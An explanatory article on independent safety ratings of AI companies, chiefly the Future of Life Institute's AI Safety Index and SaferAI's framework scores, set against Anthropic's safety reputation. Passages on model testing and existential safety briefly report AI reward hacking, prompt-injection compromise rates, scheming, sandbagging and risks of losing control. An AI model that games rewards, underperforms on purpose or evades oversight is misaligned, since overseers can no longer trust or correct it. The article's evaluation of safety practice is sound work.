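# Independent safety ratings of AI companies as a check on safety reputation

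## Safety reputation and what a rating can test

Independent safety ratings of AI companies are published assessments in which an outside body grades the developers of advanced AI models on what they do and disclose about the models' risks. The best known are the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit; the ratings of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management; and AI Lab Watch, a checklist kept by a single analyst. Each can be compared with a company's safety reputation, which here means how seriously outsiders believe the company takes safety, regardless of its measured practices. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, has the strongest such reputation.

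### Why outsiders go by reputation

Ideally, anyone judging how carefully a company handles dangerous technology would examine its tests before a release, the security around its model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model), and the meetings where managers decide whether to release it or wait. Outsiders see very little of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how developers build, evaluate and safeguard these systems as "largely opaque" to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. They note that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Such material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a company's defences would also help an attacker.

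To get past the secrecy, an auditor of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose would need model internals, records of training and governance, interviews with staff, and experts who can interpret all of it. They sort audits into four levels of assurance, according to how little the auditor has to take on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Their paper argues for more auditing, and some of its authors work at organisations that assess AI companies or models (SaferAI among them), so they have an interest in the shortage of auditing they describe. But the companies' behaviour supports them on access. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, four of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report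 Warns*. Access may be widening at some of the others. In early December 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, noted that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company.

Even the documents that companies publish are hard to compare. The main one is the safety framework, a company's policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cyber capabilities and on autonomous behaviour by models, but some developers add other risks, and the level of detail varies considerably. A reader who studied one whole framework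 would still not know whether it was strict or lax by industry standards.

Most people use an AI company's reputation as a proxy for how safely it acts. Reputation is easy to find out and may well be accurate. But it can diverge from the company's conduct without outsiders noticing, because they can't see the facts that would reveal the difference.

### The company usually called safety-focused

Press descriptions of Anthropic have been consistent for years. In July 2023 the New York Times called it "a safety-focused A.I. start-up" in the introduction above a feature by Roose (2023), *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. In February 2026 TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) described a company that "has cast itself as the most safety-conscious of the top research labs". In November, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's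 culture clash* that it "has long positioned itself as the most responsible AI lab".

The later two phrases describe how Anthropic presents itself, not what a reporter found about its practices. The company's website calls it "an AI safety and research company". That label has some basis in fact. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and Nolan reports that it had a safety team before it had a product. An independent trust can elect a majority of its board. But a company with good motives and a sound structure could still have poor testing or security.

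By late 2026, a lot of money depended on Anthropic's reputation for safety. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in an offering that Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* put at $81.3 billion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a statement signed by Nobel laureates and co-founders of the AI companies Hugging Face and xAI, among others. The signatories accused Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes an older complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that Anthropic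 has focused on possible catastrophes and neglected the ordinary harms of present systems since its first safety policy.

Like the praise, the attack does not measure the company's safety. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian report on the statement, points out that the signatories' accusation concerns the company's stance and that they did not test its models. Settling the matter requires evidence gathered in the same way for Anthropic and its competitors, which the ratings are supposed to supply.

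### Four questions about a reputation

"Safety-focused" is a loose phrase. It can mean that Anthropic takes more care than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or that it takes enough care, and the evidence for one claim may be no evidence for the other. A rating can help with four separate questions:

- Does the company rank first among those graded?
- How well does it do against a fixed standard?
- Does its lead hold on every subject?
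- Does its grade change when its conduct does?

A company's rank is its place relative to the others graded. An absolute grade is a score against a fixed standard, which every company may fail. If eight pupils sit a mathematics exam with a pass mark of 50% and the best pupil scores 40%, she ranks first but fails. Her parents can learn from her rank that no classmate did better, but they need her mark to learn that she cannot yet do most of the syllabus. Rank and grade can also change independently. If every pupil gains 15 points by the next term, she passes and nobody's rank changes. If she moves to a stronger school and scores 40% again, she may come last.

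Ratings of AI companies can also lead readers to confuse "safest" with "safe". Anthropic came first in the July 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and within days the journalist Krishan (2026) described it in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* as the safest AI company in the world. That is a fair paraphrase of its rank, but the grade doesn't show that the company is safe.

A rater has to choose its fixed standard, and a company that scores badly may object to the choice. SaferAI's researchers took theirs from established risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, arguing in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the public may expect a similar level of assurance from AI companies. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the July 2026 index, told the news agency AFP that the institute's method did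 not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download. Both positions have some merit. A low absolute grade measures how far a company is from the rater's chosen standard, not the probability of disaster.

Whether a company leads on every subject depends on how the rater divides up the field. The AI Safety Index collects evidence on indicators, each a single practice or fact such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, and groups them into domains that each receive one grade. The July 2026 edition had 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme dangers such as losing control of very advanced AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. A reputation, by contrast, is one overall impression, even though a company might publish excellent research and guard its model weights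 badly. Khlaaf's complaint is about one subject, everyday harm, on which she thinks the general impression is misleading. Anthropic led in five of the six domains. It may have earned that lead, or the graders may have carried a good overall impression from one subject to the next, which psychologists call the halo effect.

A dated change in Anthropic's policy can help test whether a rating responds to changes in conduct. Anthropic made a pause commitment in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. It promised to stop developing or deploying a model if required safeguards were not in place. According to Exame, the company could have had to halt development even while competitors continued. In February 2026, it dropped the unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company did not feel such commitments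 made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a rating measures conduct, this change should affect the grade unless improvements elsewhere offset it.

A company's rank is a poor way to detect this sort of change. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. When the leading companies all retreat together, their order may not change, so only an absolute grade can show the decline. Every rating also has an evidence cut-off. For the July 2026 index it was 3 June, so nothing a company did after that date could affect its grade.

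### Promises, disclosed practice and the models themselves

Raters also differ in what they put under examination, and some of their disagreements come from this alone.

SaferAI grades companies' written promises by scoring each company's safety framework against 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the scale, on which 0% means that the framework does not mention a principle and 100% means exemplary implementation. Anyone can check a score against the same document. But a company may ignore a good policy, or do careful work that it never wrote down. When SaferAI published its July 2025 results, Google DeepMind said that the report did not take into account all of its safety efforts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures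 such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on the security of model weights. If that pattern is general, promises are least reliable on weight security, which outsiders have almost no means of checking.

The Future of Life Institute's panel looks mainly at the practices companies disclose. Its evidence includes research papers, benchmark results, the companies' survey answers and their model cards, in which developers report on a model's testing and limits. Such evidence reflects conduct more closely than a policy does. The institute called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice after comparing the public messaging of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct. But because the grades mix disclosure with practice, a low grade for a company that publishes little and ignores surveys may reflect either bad practice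 or mere silence. It is reasonable to count silence as a failing in a company that asks for public trust, but that is a judgment about accountability and does not show how well the company's engineers do their work.

The third approach tests a company's models directly instead of relying on the company's account of itself. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced one such index. Testers send each model harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, then combine how often it refuses the harmful ones with how often it complies with the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias and manipulation. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop their own models, helped write the accompanying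 list of risks.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a broader tracker in late 2026, with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as autonomous agents. Its results do not closely match any company's reputation. On reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. But two other Google models did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Anthropic's models therefore rank near the top on both tests without leading either, while Google's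 rank at opposite ends depending on the model and the test.

Test results like these are evidence of how a product will behave for customers. They cannot show who inside the company has the power to stop a release, how well the company protects its model weights, or what it does with models it keeps for internal use. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can come from a model that no customer ever uses. A company's safety reputation also covers these internal matters, so a good test result can confirm only part of it.

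### The ratings from 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a count by Stanford researchers and colleagues of what developers disclose (later editions in May 2024 and December 2025).
- April 2024: AI Lab Watch, one analyst's checklist of what developers should do and what they are doing.
- October 2024: SaferAI's first round of ratings.
- November 2024: first AI Safety Index, on six companies.
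- July 2025: second AI Safety Index and, on the same day, SaferAI's second round.
- August 2025: an academic count of the voluntary commitments to the White House that companies had kept.
- December 2025: third AI Safety Index, and SaferAI's paper on the frameworks of twelve developers.
- July 2026: fourth AI Safety Index, on nine companies, still the edition on the Future of Life Institute home page in early December.
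- Late 2026: Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests models.
- December 2026: Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which also tests models.

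## The Future of Life Institute's expert panel

The AI Safety Index records expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on the leading AI developers, gives it to a panel of outside experts and averages their grades. It has done this four times, most recently in July 2026.

### From indicators to grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute first choose the indicators. For the July 2026 edition, they kept all 35 from the previous edition and added two under current harms, one on a company's response to major safety incidents involving its products and one on its work for armed forces.

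The six domains draw on different material. Risk assessment covers the tests a company has run on its flagship model, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the access the company gave outside testers. Current harms relies heavily on scores from public safety benchmarks. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators, but not its scores, for safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of published research, among other evidence, for existential safety. Governance and accountability is narrower than its name suggests, since three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the other is the company's legal structure. The ten indicators on information sharing include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and its stance on AI safety laws.

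The institute chose the nine companies by starting from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why it included Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Last place in the index therefore means last among nine prominent developers, and many smaller ones might do worse.

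Most of the evidence that staff gathered before the June cut-off was public. It included research, test results, company policies, interviews with executives and their testimony to governments. Press investigations revealed some practices that companies had not disclosed. On 20 April the institute also e-mailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. This edition added questions about a company's financial, governance and commercial ties to the outside evaluators it uses. Four companies did not answer, including xAI, which failed to do so for the first time since the first edition.

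The staff arranged all this in grading sheets, with the companies side by side under each indicator. On cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic's entry covers three sets of hacking tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and a simulated attack on a corporate network, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 is longer and includes 15 emulated networks and open-ended attempts to find flaws in widely used software. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are "Not Mentioned". The sheets name the companies, so a halo effect is possible, although the detail gives reviewers something other than reputation to judge by.

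Seven people graded the July 2026 edition. Four are academics in AI or machine learning: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal; and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Yi Zeng is a professor at Renmin University who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Trager was the only new reviewer since December 2025. Only four of the six reviewers named in the July 2025 edition remain.

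Reviewers gave the companies letter grades only in the domains that matched their own expertise. The institute supplied scales with absolute standards but set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer could base a current-harms grade mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits over suicides, and both would be following the instructions. This lets experts disregard an indicator that means little in practice, but it also means that two reviewers who agree on the facts can give different grades.

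The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain to get a domain score, then averaged the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth of the total however many indicators it has. If reviewers weight all indicators within a domain equally, each indicator on existential safety counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each one on information sharing for 1/60.

### Grades in four editions

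The table gives each company's overall grade and score in each edition. An A+ corresponds to a score of 4.3. A dash means the institute did not grade the company in that edition. The institute dates its first edition to November 2024 on its website and to December 2024 in its July 2025 report.

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
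| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
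| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Anthropic has ranked first in every edition, and no company has received an overall grade of B- or higher. Google DeepMind was second in the first edition, and OpenAI has been second since. Anthropic's lead over the runner-up was 0.58 points in the first edition and 0.38 in July 2026.

The domain grades of the top three in July 2026 were:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
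|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |

The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, although all three companies received a C+, so OpenAI's lead must come from the unpublished decimal scores. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. But the reviewers also faulted Anthropic for having no independent audit and little outside involvement, which is a serious gap for a company whose reputation rests on safety. The institute ranks Anthropic first on existential safety, although Anthropic and OpenAI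 received the same letter grade there.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B- on current harms, a full grade step below OpenAI's B. In December 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave no company a better letter grade than Anthropic in any domain, but Anthropic shared the top grade in three. It tied with OpenAI on risk assessment, and with both OpenAI and Google DeepMind on safety frameworks and existential safety.

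Across the last three editions, Anthropic's domain grades can be compared with those of its best rival in 18 cases. Anthropic alone had the highest letter grade in 11 cases, tied for it in six and was behind in one. It led alone in governance and information sharing in all three editions. In risk assessment and existential safety, the two domains closest to what people usually mean by catastrophic risk, it led alone only in July 2025. The index therefore supports Anthropic's reputation as the most careful of the leading companies, but much of that support comes from how the company governs itself and how much it tells the public.

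### How scores become letters

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a B- is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. The institute calls these values "grade boundaries", and the published letters fit a rule of rounding down, in which a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached. All 30 overall grades in the first table follow this rule. Anthropic's 2.66 in July 2026 was 0.04 short of a B-, so it received a C+, but rounding to the nearest letter would have made it a B-.

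The domain letter grades also seem to be rounded down. Anthropic's six grades from July 2026 convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, below its published score of 2.66. Each of the other eight companies also has a converted average below its published score, as expected if every domain grade is rounded down.

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, just over the boundary for a C+, and 2.28 in July 2026, just under it, so the institute marked the company as having fallen a grade. A single reviewer could account for the whole difference. If four reviewers graded OpenAI in a domain and one of them gave it a C instead of a B-, that reviewer's score would be 0.7 points lower. Divided by four reviewers and then by six domains, this would lower the overall score by about 0.03. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the two editions, so the lower grade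 is no evidence that OpenAI became less safe.

In the text of its results, the Future of Life Institute once mistakenly gives OpenAI a C+ next to the score of 2.28. Its table has a C, which fits the rule and matches the grade in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also summarizes the existential safety results by saying that no company exceeded a C-. This is true but gives a poor idea of the results, because the best grade was a D+, one step lower.

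Larger gaps between companies' scores are harder to dismiss. To match Anthropic in July 2026, OpenAI would have needed about 2.3 more points in total across its six domain scores. The reviewers' average grade would have had to rise by more than a full letter in each of two domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so their order is not meaningful.

### Existential safety

Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade on existential safety in July 2026, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. No company had scored above a D in the previous two editions. For this grade, the reviewers consider a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, how it monitors and restrains models used inside the company, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

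The top three companies lost the most marks on strategy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel found that even these companies had no explicit safety strategy, and scored them above the rest only for their research and their help to outside researchers. Several reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the risk of permanently losing control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". On the index's website, Krueger called the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" and said chief executives were still not telling people how unprepared their companies were.

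The panel also had doubts about the research itself. Much of it concerns interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. One reviewer argued that interpretability cannot be the main defence, because spotting a problem does not prevent it and the method catches most problems but not all. The reviewer added that researchers who concentrate on a model's internals neglect the circumstances in which people use it. Another reviewer questioned alignment, the effort to make a model do what people intend, as a primary strategy. In some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, the model had arguably been too willing to do what its user wanted. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, met similar distrust because this text may not show how the model reached its answer.

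Specialists disagree about these arguments, which concern research strategy. The arguments are strongest against a company that relies on one technique and weaker against one that combines several, since monitoring might catch a flaw that interpretability misses. The complaint about missing plans is more basic, because it is fair to ask a company that expects to build systems more capable than people how it intends to control them, whichever techniques it favours.

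How much this domain should count is debatable. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, and says it highlights the subject because planning has become urgent. Including the domain affects the overall grades. A D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so without this domain Anthropic's average in July 2026 would have been about 2.9 (a B-) and OpenAI's a little over 2.4 (a C+), while Google DeepMind would have kept its C. A reader who thinks extreme risks are remote can therefore judge the leaders somewhat more favorably than their overall grades suggest, but one who thinks these risks outweigh everything else has more reason to look at the D+, where the letter grade shows no lead for Anthropic over OpenAI.

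### Objections and the institute's answers

The most obvious weakness of the index is that the institute cannot check what companies tell it. The institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It therefore chooses indicators on which there is meaningful public evidence. For instance, it does not grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

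The ratings still rely partly on self-reporting. For the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the grading sheets list Anthropic and Meta as having fully implemented most of their safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "in progress". The source given for Anthropic's entry is its own survey answer, so a reviewer cannot tell whether Anthropic is further along or describes itself more generously. Candour can also count against a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use of a model, and the testers did not finish until after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute then told OpenAI to assess such risks earlier. This is sensible advice, but nobody can say whether the companies that disclosed nothing on this point do any better.

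Companies in different countries also disclose different things. Chinese developers work under binding rules and official standards, so they have less reason to publish the voluntary commitments common in the United States. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in July 2025 that it was scoring them on norms less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. In the July 2026 edition, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law for each domain and let them decide how much credit to give for it. This may help, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still failed the risk assessment domain, where reviewers found little or nothing to judge. The institute says it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

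Outsiders cannot audit the grading because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It publishes extracts from the reviewers' written reasons without names, and it accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. Confidentiality may protect reviewers from pressure by companies, but it also means readers cannot tell whether a C+ reflects broad agreement or an average of As and Ds. The panel did split over governance at the weaker companies. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Outsiders could also use the individual grades to test for a halo effect, by checking whether reviewers who rated Anthropic highly in one domain did so in the rest. The institute could release the grades without names and still give reviewers most of the same protection.

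The reviewers' comments on military work give some reason to doubt that Anthropic benefited from a halo effect. They criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but credited its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If anything, they may have been harder on Anthropic than on its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military use, yet according to the Future of Life Institute the reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. If they held Anthropic to a higher standard because of its reputation, then its reputation still affected its grade.

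Another objection is that the institute is not neutral on AI policy. It says on its home page that it advocates for policies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. In March 2023 it circulated an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Its first recommendation to Anthropic in the July 2026 index was to reverse the company's retreat from its pause commitment, which is close to what the institute campaigns for.

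The institute answers that outside reviewers do all the scoring, that it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that its staff apply the same search rules to every company. This answers only part of the objection, because the institute still chooses the indicators, the evidence and the people, and some of those people hold similar views on policy. But a preference for strict regulation would tend to lower every company's grades and would not obviously put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, so the ranking is less exposed to this bias than the absolute grades are.

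Under information sharing, reviewers consider whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI and communicate them to outsiders. This indicator could help Anthropic in particular. The public benefits from hearing such warnings from people who know the technology. But the warnings also contribute heavily to a company's reputation for caring about safety, and leaders can give them without changing how the company builds its models. The index therefore counts some reputation-building as safety conduct.

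Two other indicators in the same domain reward cooperation with the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the index's survey. The institute says the survey fills gaps in public information, and it does. Google DeepMind, for example, used it to share details of a whistleblowing policy that it had not published. But a company that answers can therefore gain twice, once for answering and again for what its answers contain.

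The other indicator is endorsement of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute describes the broad coalition behind the statement in its definition of the indicator but leaves out its own central role. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) identified the institute as the organiser, and the institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), describes the institute as having launched the initiative. Russell, one of the index's reviewers, signed the statement. The indicator was already in the edition that Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company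 Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* on 2 December 2025, within six weeks of the statement's release.

The institute includes this indicator because it sees an endorsement, especially from a company's leaders, as a public commitment to restraint. That is a defensible view of safety, but it is also the institute's own political position, and a company could reject a ban while running excellent tests. The indicator probably changed little. By the July 2026 edition, six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The only chief executive to sign was Zhang Peng of Z.ai, which still got a D for information sharing.

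Neither indicator can explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, since both companies answered the survey and neither company's leadership endorsed the statement. But either indicator could change a company's grade if its score is near a boundary. If a reviewer panel weighted the ten indicators equally, moving a company from an F to an A on one of them would add 0.4 to its domain score and nearly 0.07 to its overall score. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B- in July 2026, so under those assumptions a signature from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have raised its grade.

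## SaferAI's scoring of written safety frameworks

SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks are much easier to check than the grades in the AI Safety Index, because SaferAI publishes its reason for every score and the passages it relied on. Anyone who thinks a score is wrong can look up the passages and explain why.

### From a policy to a percentage

The March 2026 version of SaferAI's paper covers twelve companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a safety framework and then did so. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, made the same promise but had not published a framework. They received no score, even though they had done less than the company in last place.

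The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, how it searches for new ones, and whether it works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had become too dangerous or its safeguards too weak.
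- Risk treatment covers the protection of model weights, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

For each criterion, the researchers choose one of seven scores based on how much of a checklist the framework covers. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for a comprehensive treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because it takes more precision to tell a bare mention from none. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

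The researchers then combine the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is. Covering the main risks known from research and justifying any omissions each count for 5% of the total, while a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference counts for less than 0.2%. SaferAI publishes the weights, so a reader who cares more about independent testing can change them. On a few criteria, a company can earn marks in another way. For example, if it commits to strong outside verification of its security measures, it does not need to describe them in as much detail.

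One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency across companies. The team scored twelve companies on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 scores, and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining them.

### Risk tolerance at Anthropic and Meta

One criterion is whether a company has said, at least in words, how much risk it will accept in each area it monitors. For example, it might describe an outcome it must prevent, or name a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

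Anthropic scored 25%. In the version of the RSP that SaferAI assessed (version 2.2, from May 2025), the company commits to "keep risks below acceptable levels" but does not define an acceptable level. SaferAI gave it some credit because its capability thresholds imply a limit. One of these thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. But a threshold for what a model can do doesn't specify how much harm, or what chance of harm, Anthropic would accept once its safeguards were in place.

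Meta scored 75% on the same criterion. Its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. This gives outsiders something specific to hold Meta to, although Meta does not state how likely an outcome would have to be before the company would stop.

Two related criteria require probabilities. Anthropic scored 0% on both, and Meta scored 10% and 0%. Averaging the three criteria gives Anthropic 8% and Meta 28%. Neither company described a process for choosing its tolerance, such as consulting the public or regulators, which reduced their scores for the whole topic of defining acceptable risk to 7% and 22%. Meta's 22% was the highest of the twelve companies.

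This is a serious gap in documents that are supposed to limit risk. If a company has not defined an acceptable level of risk, outsiders cannot show that it has exceeded one. Yet Meta's 50-point lead over Anthropic on the first criterion is worth only 1.2 points overall, because the criterion carries about 2.3% of the total weight. Anthropic still finished 13 points ahead, mainly because it scored much higher on governance and risk treatment.

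### Scores in March 2026

The table shows the main results. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
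| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
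| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% | 51% |

Anthropic ranks first, but its lead is too small to mean much. Moving it from 50% to 25% on one of the two most heavily weighted criteria would lower its total by 1.25 points and put it behind OpenAI. SaferAI's researchers accept that reasonable people might disagree by one step on the scale, especially where a company's wording is ambiguous. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the main results and 39% in the appendix, and the peer ceiling is 51% in the results, 52% in the appendix and 54% in the abstract. If OpenAI's higher figure is used in each dimension, its total equals Anthropic's.

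Anthropic and OpenAI's lead over the other companies is more secure. They were the only two to score above 25%, and changing a few disputed scores would not close the gap between them and Google DeepMind or Meta.

Anthropic did best where it had written down procedures and named the people responsible. It scored 100% for committing to repeat its tests at fixed intervals and whenever it substantially increased the computing power behind a model. It was the only company with a dedicated executive risk officer and the only one with a clear oversight body outside its board. It scored 90% on whistleblowing for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contract terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

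OpenAI was stronger at deciding which dangers to look for. It divided the risk of losing control of a model into several categories, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. SaferAI marked Anthropic down for leaving out both loss of control and persuasion. Anthropic said it left out persuasion because nobody yet understood the capability well enough, but SaferAI's researchers thought this was a reason to study it more. Anthropic also received 0% for identifying unknown risks. No company scored above 10%, but one might expect better from a company with Anthropic's reputation.

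The twelve scored especially low on measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%. OpenAI described how a safe model should behave, and Google DeepMind mentioned research it was doing, but neither gave tests that would show whether its approach worked. Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" for the safety of more advanced models but didn't explain how it would make that case.

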